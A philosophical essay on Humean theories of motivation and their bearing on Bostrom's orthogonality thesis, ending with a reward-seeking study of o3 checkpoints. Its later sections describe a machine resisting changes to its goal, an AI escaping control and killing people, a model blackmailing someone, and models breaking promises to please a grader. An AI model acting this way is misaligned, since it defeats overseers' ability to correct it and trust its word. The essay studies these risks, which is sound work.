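Suppose a teacher has promised to return his students' papers tomorrow, and friends invite him to a party tonight. He stays in to mark the papers and says he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do. The philosopher John Searle thinks such remarks reflect a real difference between wanting something and regarding it as an obligation. Kant and many later philosophers have also thought that duty moves people in a way that desire does not.

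Sinhababu replies that an aversion to breaking the promise moves the teacher. The teacher feels anxious when he imagines facing the students empty-handed, as people do about things they are averse to, and he would feel relieved if they released him from the promise. People often use "want" only for positive desires, which is why he says he does not "want" to mark the papers.

An opponent could say that a belief about duty produces the same anxiety. Sinhababu answers that the opponent needs aversion anyway to explain other cases. A man surrounded by bees feels anxious and moves away, and no moral belief explains this. Aversion explains his anxiety and movement, so the simpler theory uses aversion to explain the teacher's too.

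Some conscientious people feel no such struggle and hardly consider the party. Sinhababu attributes their calm to a lack of vivid images. If someone offered his family $100 for him to jump from a fourth-floor window, he would refuse without picturing the fall. If a billionaire instead offered $100 million to Doctors Without Borders, he would have to consider it seriously, and his aversion to death would become violent as he imagined hitting the ground. Similarly, a teacher who knows he will keep his promise has no need to imagine breaking it.

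This is a good argument that a desire motivates people when they act from duty, but it does not explain where the desire came from. The teacher may have become averse to breaking the promise because he believed it bound him, and Smith could accept everything Sinhababu says about how the aversion feels. To defend the reasoning claim, Sinhababu needs to show that apparently new desires come from older desires.

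### Roberta and the textile workers

Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983) offers an apparent counterexample. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town and is only vaguely aware of suffering elsewhere. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, who suffer from low wages and brown lung disease, and whose employers use violence and other illegal means to keep out unions. She is shocked and dismayed, and decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets supporting a boycott. Darwall thinks that her awareness of the workers' suffering moves her, and that she need not have had an earlier desire to relieve suffering.

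Sinhababu takes Roberta's dismay at the film as evidence that she already wanted people not to suffer. People feel displeasure when they learn that the world is further from what they want than they had thought, and the film showed her that many more people were suffering than she had supposed.

Darwall had anticipated a reply of this kind and objected that Roberta need not have seen the workers' plight as an opportunity to satisfy a general desire to relieve suffering. Sinhababu agrees that she did not. She wants people not to suffer, whoever helps them, and would be glad if someone else solved the problem first. Darwall also objected that a person with this desire would have looked for ways to satisfy it. Sinhababu answers that desires can lie dormant. He strongly wants his mother to be safe, but seldom thinks about it because he believes she is. If he learned she was in danger, he would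 think of little else.

He then imagines Pinkerton, who despises working-class people and enjoys seeing them defeated. Pinkerton watches the same film, understands the workers' situation as vividly as Roberta does, and looks for a summer job helping the employers break the union. The example shows that imagination alone does not determine what a person will do, but an opponent can explain the difference without mentioning desire, perhaps by saying that Roberta believes other people's suffering is a reason to help them and Pinkerton does not. Sinhababu concedes in a footnote that his opponents may replace desire with whatever state they think provides the motivation.

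Roberta's dismay is therefore the better evidence, but she feels it during the film, so it cannot by itself show that she had the aversion beforehand. If she had winced at a neighbour's injury as a child, that would support Sinhababu, but Darwall does not say whether she did. As with Hume's skater, one can say either that Roberta had the desire all along or that she had only a tendency to form it. On Sinhababu's account, these descriptions have different consequences, because a standing desire should also affect a person's attention and feelings on other occasions.

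### Moral beliefs that do not motivate

Sinhababu uses the two principles to solve Smith's three-part puzzle. He keeps the view that moral judgments are beliefs, but gives up the view that they motivate on their own. On his account, emotions lead to moral beliefs roughly as colour experiences lead to beliefs about colour. We believe that a lemon is yellow because it looks yellow, and that cheating a friend would be wrong because the thought of it makes us feel guilty.

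The emotional disposition that produces the guilt also contains a desire, and this desire usually keeps us from cheating. Belief and motivation tend to occur together because they have a common cause. A person can also form a moral belief from argument or testimony, and act on it because she has a separate desire not to do wrong. If she has neither that desire nor the emotion, her belief will not motivate her. This fits Smith's example of the depressed man and his unanswered letters.

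The comparison with colour raises a problem about error. Suppose two colleagues know the same facts about a ruthless negotiator, but one admires him and the other feels contempt. Sinhababu says that a trait is a virtue if accurate admiration represents it objectively. But if their feelings differ only because they want people to have different traits, and desires represent nothing, it is hard to see what could make one feeling accurate and the other inaccurate.

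To support the account, Sinhababu cites experiments in which psychologists changed people's moral judgments by changing how they felt. In one, from *Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment* (2008) by Simone Schnall, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, people who read moral stories near a bin treated with a foul-smelling spray judged the actions more harshly than people who smelled nothing. Later work has weakened this evidence. Landy and Goodwin pooled 50 studies in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015) and found an average effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation, which disappeared when they corrected for publication bias.

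Sinhababu also cites Haidt's work on "moral dumbfounding", in which people hold on to a moral verdict after they run out of reasons for it. This suggests that something other than explicit reasoning, plausibly a feeling, sustains the verdict. Finally, he notes that psychopaths have defects both in moral motivation and in their grasp of moral concepts, which is what he expects of people who lack moral emotions. Philosophers who think that moral judgments motivate by themselves can also explain this, by saying that people who do not fully grasp moral concepts do not make genuine moral judgments and so have none to motivate them. All this evidence is about how people arrive at moral beliefs, and none of it directly tests whether a moral belief could create a desire.

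### Strength, authority and simplicity

Bagnoli (2018), in *Reflective Efficacy*, argues that Sinhababu's theory cannot explain what happens when people deliberate well. She imagines Al, who craves all the energy on a spaceship but knows that some must last for the days ahead. Al should recognise a reason to hold back, however strong his craving. If the strength of his desires alone determines what he does, Bagnoli says, he has no standpoint from which to ask whether the strongest desire is the right one to follow. She adds that the theory cannot explain how someone acts on a desire that he considers more important but feels less intensely.

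Sinhababu can answer the last point, since he distinguishes how violent a desire feels from how much power it has over action. A calm desire to survive the voyage can defeat a violent craving. He can also explain why Al might refuse even to weigh the craving. In 2009 he discussed an example from T. M. Scanlon, in which the head of a philosophy department sets aside his personal interests when he makes official decisions. Sinhababu attributes this to a strong desire not to base those decisions on personal interests. Because the head knows that he will not act on these interests, he treats what would satisfy them as out of reach, as if a physical barrier stood in the way.

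This explains why the head of department gives his rule authority, but not whether he is right to do so. Sinhababu says his account is neutral on that question. His reply is fair if he is only describing how people are motivated, but Bagnoli objects that an account of rational agency has to say more.

Sinhababu's account of intention faces a more ordinary difficulty. He holds that a person intends something if she desires it, expects a situation in which she could make it more likely, and would act at once if she believed the situation had arrived. A smoker who is trying to quit might know that he would accept a cigarette if he were at Friday's party now, but he hopes to be stronger by then and has made no plan to smoke. On this definition he seems to intend to smoke on Friday, although most people would say he has not made up his mind.

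Bagnoli also doubts that a simple theory explains more because it is simple. Sinhababu answers that simplicity should decide only between theories that account for all the evidence. Everyone accepts that hunger, thirst and lust involve desires, and nobody has an equally uncontroversial case of a belief that creates a desire by itself. If desires can explain the disputed cases too, he sees no reason to add another kind of motivation.

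That is a good reason to try the Humean explanation first, but the theory is less simple than it looks. Sinhababu posits fewer kinds of motivating state than his opponents do, but he often has to posit more individual desires, such as Roberta's dormant aversion to suffering. Simplicity alone cannot settle whether those desires exist, which is a question for psychology.

### A theory about human beings

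Some Humeans hold that every possible agent must act from desires, because that is part of what acting means. Sinhababu's theory is more modest, covering only the actions that human beings are psychologically capable of performing. He defends it as the best explanation of how people act, think and feel, and says in a footnote to the 2009 paper that he does not think it is a necessary truth.

Restricting the theory to human beings does not weaken Sinhababu's argument about the moral puzzle. If moral judgments had to be beliefs that motivate by themselves, and human beings could not have such beliefs, then human beings could not make moral judgments, even if some other creature could. But he leaves open the possibility of a nonhuman agent whose moral beliefs would move it to act without the help of any existing desire.

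## Which Humean claim the orthogonality thesis needs, 2012–2026

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis its standard statement in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that a possible agent lies at almost every point. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent agent can still be unreasonable in other ways. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this man irrational. Bostrom does not need to decide whether Parfit is right, because the man could still be a superb planner.

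Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to become unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. He also limits the thesis to what is logically possible, and leaves open how easy a particular agent would be to build.

The main philosophical challenge to the thesis is what the legal scholar John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), calls the "motivating belief objection". Laid out in full, it has three steps:

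1. A sufficiently intelligent agent acquires certain moral beliefs.
2. Those beliefs necessarily motivate any agent that holds them.
3. This motivation overrides the agent's other desires.

If all three are true, no highly intelligent agent could keep pursuing a wicked goal. Bostrom first answers with Hume's theory of motivation. If moral beliefs do not necessarily motivate, the objection fails at its second step.

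### A machine that thinks its goal is wrong

Suppose a firm builds a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine plans far better than any human, and the best site for its next factory is an inhabited town. While studying the townspeople, it reads a lot of moral philosophy and comes to believe that destroying the town would be wrong.

If any belief can occur without the matching desire, the machine may carry on even though it believes that it is doing wrong, because it has no desire to stop.

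Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was mistaken. The machine's moral belief might give it some desire to spare the town, but a weaker one than its desire for paperclips. Danaher expects a committed moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, to insist that moral beliefs would override other desires. But greed often outweighs moral motives in human beings, and the realist needs to explain why this would never happen in a machine.

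Or perhaps the machine never forms the belief. It might know all about steel and predict exactly what people will call wrong, yet never judge anything wrong itself. It would then be intelligent in Bostrom's sense without having moral beliefs. Danaher thinks this possibility is hard to rule out, because an agent can be good at getting what it wants without having true beliefs about every subject.

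Bostrom also suggests that a powerful system might be so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire. Such a system would have no moral beliefs, so the objection would not apply to it. Danaher finds this hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as working like a belief. Still, any one of these possibilities would save the thesis without Hume's theory, so Bostrom is right that he can draw on the theory without presupposing it.

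### Why the action claim is not enough

Bostrom's summary of Hume conflates two claims. He begins with the action claim, that action always requires a desire, and concludes that "belief and motive are separate", which is closer to the separability claim. This conclusion does not follow. Smith accepts the action claim, but he also thinks that a rational agent who believes an act is right will tend to form a desire to do it. On his view, the machine's belief about the town could create a desire to spare it, and the machine could act on that desire by cancelling the factory. The machine would then have put morality before paperclips, which is consistent with the action claim because a desire would still have motivated everything it did.

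The separability claim comes closest to what Bostrom needs, because it contradicts the view that moral beliefs necessarily motivate. It still falls short because it concerns one belief at a time, whereas the machine might have to hold many moral beliefs and lack every matching desire. Cases such as Smith's depressed man also do not show that a properly working and far more intelligent mind could be equally unmoved by its moral beliefs. A Humean could extend the claim to all moral beliefs at once and to every level of intelligence, but the extended claim would be so close to the orthogonality thesis that anyone who doubted one would doubt the other.

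If the reasoning claim were true of every possible mind, nobody could argue the machine out of its goal. It could reason from a desire for paperclips only to desires for things like wire, electricity and land to build on. Its engineers could still change the goal by retraining it, since retraining is not reasoning. But Sinhababu defends the claim only for human beings, and whether it holds for humans doesn't determine whether it holds for machines. Engineers might build a machine that drops any goal it becomes confident is wrong, even if no human belief has ever created a desire by itself, or one whose moral beliefs create no desires, even if human moral beliefs always do.

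Bostrom cites Lewis, Smith and Sinhababu in a footnote as recent defenders of the Humean theory. But Lewis's proof does not supply the missing premise either, because it concerns only an exact match between desire and belief about the good.

### Possible, rational or likely

People who argue about the paperclip machine may be asking whether it could exist, whether it could be fully rational, or whether the systems companies train are likely to resemble it.

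Separability bears most directly on whether the machine could exist, but some arguments for its possibility use no theory of motivation. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong imagines an immensely powerful computer that predicts events and advises an obedient device with some measurable goal. Even if the computer knew every moral truth, the device would still build the factory if that meant more paperclips. A critic could reply that the pair is not a single agent, but that would not make the townspeople any safer.

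Armstrong adds that anyone who denies the thesis for some goal must hold that no efficient machine with that goal could exist. A human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive to design one would therefore fail. This consequence is hard to believe, but it only restates the denial more vividly and is not separate evidence against it. Armstrong does not claim to have proved the thesis for machines that people could build. He thinks the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

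Williams and Smith disagree about whether the machine could be fully rational. According to the reasons claim, the machine has no reason to spare the town if no sound deliberation from its existing motivations would lead it to do so. On Smith's 1994 view, the machine is irrational if all fully rational agents would want to spare the town. Neither view predicts what the machine will do. It could have an excellent reason to spare the town and ignore that reason, just as Parfit's man ignores next Tuesday's pain.

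Separability implies only that a mind could lack moral motivation, and no Humean claim shows that trained systems are likely to be like the paperclip machine. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes the orthogonality thesis to mean that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. To argue from this thesis to catastrophe, one must also show that it is hard to give such a system the goals we want, and Tarsney is unsure how hard that will be.

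Bostrom offers one reason to expect that a machine would keep a bad goal. A machine that wants paperclips can foresee that it will make fewer of them if it stops wanting them, so it has an instrumental reason to resist the change. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that makes honouring its commitments a final goal so that others will trust it. The argument also covers only changes the machine can foresee and prevent. If a moral belief created a new desire directly, the machine might have no chance to stop it.

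### Could the machine reason its way out?

In *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), written for Oxford University Press's blog, the philosopher Tim Mulgan warns against ignoring Kant. He grants that a narrow machine could be very good at getting what it wants without being a rational agent in the Kantian sense. But he thinks a machine can reliably look after people only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals it may not achieve and experiences that can be painful. That machine would be a rational agent, and if Kant was right, the values of rational agents converge. They might converge, Mulgan suggests, because every rational agent wants knowledge and, in trying to understand the universe, might discover a God or a cosmic purpose that transforms its desires.

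This purpose might not favour human beings. A machine designed to be friendly might conclude that people do not matter and reluctantly set them aside. Mulgan's argument therefore raises a problem for attempts to build friendly machines, and it does not rule out the paperclip machine. The argument's weakest step is from discovering the purpose to adopting it, which Mulgan introduces with "perhaps". Hume had asked the rationalists to prove this kind of connection between a truth and every will.

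Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis on Bostrom's definition of intelligence but object to its use in the usual argument for catastrophe. That argument requires a machine intelligent enough to escape human control. They think this takes general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. They imagine a greatly improved AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. To become dangerous, it would have to work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of these thoughts could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

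Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that the machine could have this thought and not care. The paperclip machine might write excellent papers on ethics and be able to reconsider its goal, but if it wants only paperclips, it has no motive to give that goal up.

That answers the charge that the machine would have to be oddly stupid, but Dung's reply assumes that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to the goals the system already has. This is the reasoning claim applied to machines, and Müller and Cannon, who point out that people revise their goals after reflection, can reject it. Dung suggests that final goals in humans may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This seems too narrow, since people also come to care about strangers or animals for their own sake. His point that machines may differ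 from us is stronger, because the human examples show that some minds change their goals on reflection, but not that every sufficiently intelligent mind would.

Müller and Cannon also consider a machine that has moral insight but no motivation to act on it, and they ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous at all. But the paperclip machine lacks only moral motivation, and it is strongly motivated to make paperclips.

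Another argument, which Dung takes from Olle Häggström, relies on judgment internalism. If there are moral facts and a superintelligence would know them, internalism seems to imply that it would be motivated to act morally. Both moral realism and internalism have substantial support among specialists in metaethics, with about 65 per cent favouring realism and about 41 per cent favouring internalism in a 2020 survey that Dung cites.

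He replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. If the machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone in the town, an internalist will conclude that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but the machine is no less dangerous. On this version of internalism, moral beliefs necessarily motivate because a state that fails to motivate does not count as a moral belief. But then high intelligence no longer guarantees that the machine has any moral beliefs.

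### Learning morality like mathematics

A machine that ran a worldwide industry would have to know calculus, and we wouldn't expect its desire for paperclips to make it miscalculate. If it can discover abstract truths like those of mathematics, it might be expected to discover moral truths too. Sekatskaya (2026) draws this comparison cautiously in *Against Coercion*, arguing that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI systems will agree about them, as they would about a proof.

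This supports the claim that intelligence brings moral beliefs, but not that those beliefs motivate. Sekatskaya also says that recognising an obligation is different from being compelled to act on it, because free agents can break moral rules. The comparison is also weak because the machine has a motive to find its mistakes in calculus, since they may make its factory collapse. A mistake about whether the townspeople matter does it no harm as long as it predicts their behaviour correctly.

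### Values as a guide to what matters

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the idea that intelligence and goals vary independently. He argues that in living things knowledge and values evolved together, so that "intelligence is inherently value-laden". A bitter taste, for example, is both unpleasant and a sign that a berry may be poisonous. Values also direct attention, and without them an agent would face more possibilities than it could ever examine. By Heylighen's count, even a chess game of 60 turns with 30 possible moves at each could be played in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways. He thinks this problem would overwhelm a machine that served a single goal, but that language models avoid it because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training text. He says that such a model, if asked to maximise paperclip production, would never suggest using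 human flesh as raw material.

Heylighen may be right that intelligence needs some way of picking out what is relevant, but it does not have to be a moral one. Chess programs cannot examine every possible game, so they estimate which positions are likely to lead to a win. They beat the best human players this way, and winning is their only goal. A paperclip machine could likewise learn that steel and power lines are relevant to its goal. Heylighen's point about language models is stronger, but it concerns what current training tends to produce, and he qualifies it himself by warning that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss with, and that developers must train models not to do such things.

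### Whose side a trained model takes

Developers train most leading AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often automated, scores a model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scores well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether this makes a model care more about what it believes its grader rewards (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They used versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which aimed at capability and included no safety training.

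For each comparison, the researchers made two copies of a version of the model and trained them further on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards one thing while users or OpenAI's leadership want the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy then tended to do what it had learned the grader rewards, the model was siding with the grader. The researchers taught these preferences through training because a model might be suspicious of them in a prompt. They gave the two parties opposing preferences because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

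Some of the disagreements were about trivial points of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, while their responses to disagreements between other parties changed much less.

A more serious test set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and could then finish its work only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the latest version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9 per cent of the time when it had learned the reverse. For the earliest version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

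Versions of one model thus received the same kinds of belief but responded very differently, much as Roberta and Pinkerton did to the same film. This is some evidence that a model's beliefs about what people want do not determine whose wishes it will serve, and that training can change this. It also suggests that the values a model absorbs from human text may not be enough to keep it honest.

The comparison assumes that the versions acquired the same beliefs. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later versions had learned the documents better, and concluded that this did not adequately explain the trend. But the models did not always recall the documents while working, the extra training may have changed more than their beliefs, and the trend comes from a single training run.

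Even without these doubts, the experiment would not establish the separability claim. The documents described what graders reward and what leaders want, and were not meant to teach the models that breaking a promise is wrong. Even if a model did believe that, its behaviour would not show whether it lacked a desire to keep its word or had one that a stronger desire outweighed. The method also cannot distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, so it cannot identify a model's final goal.
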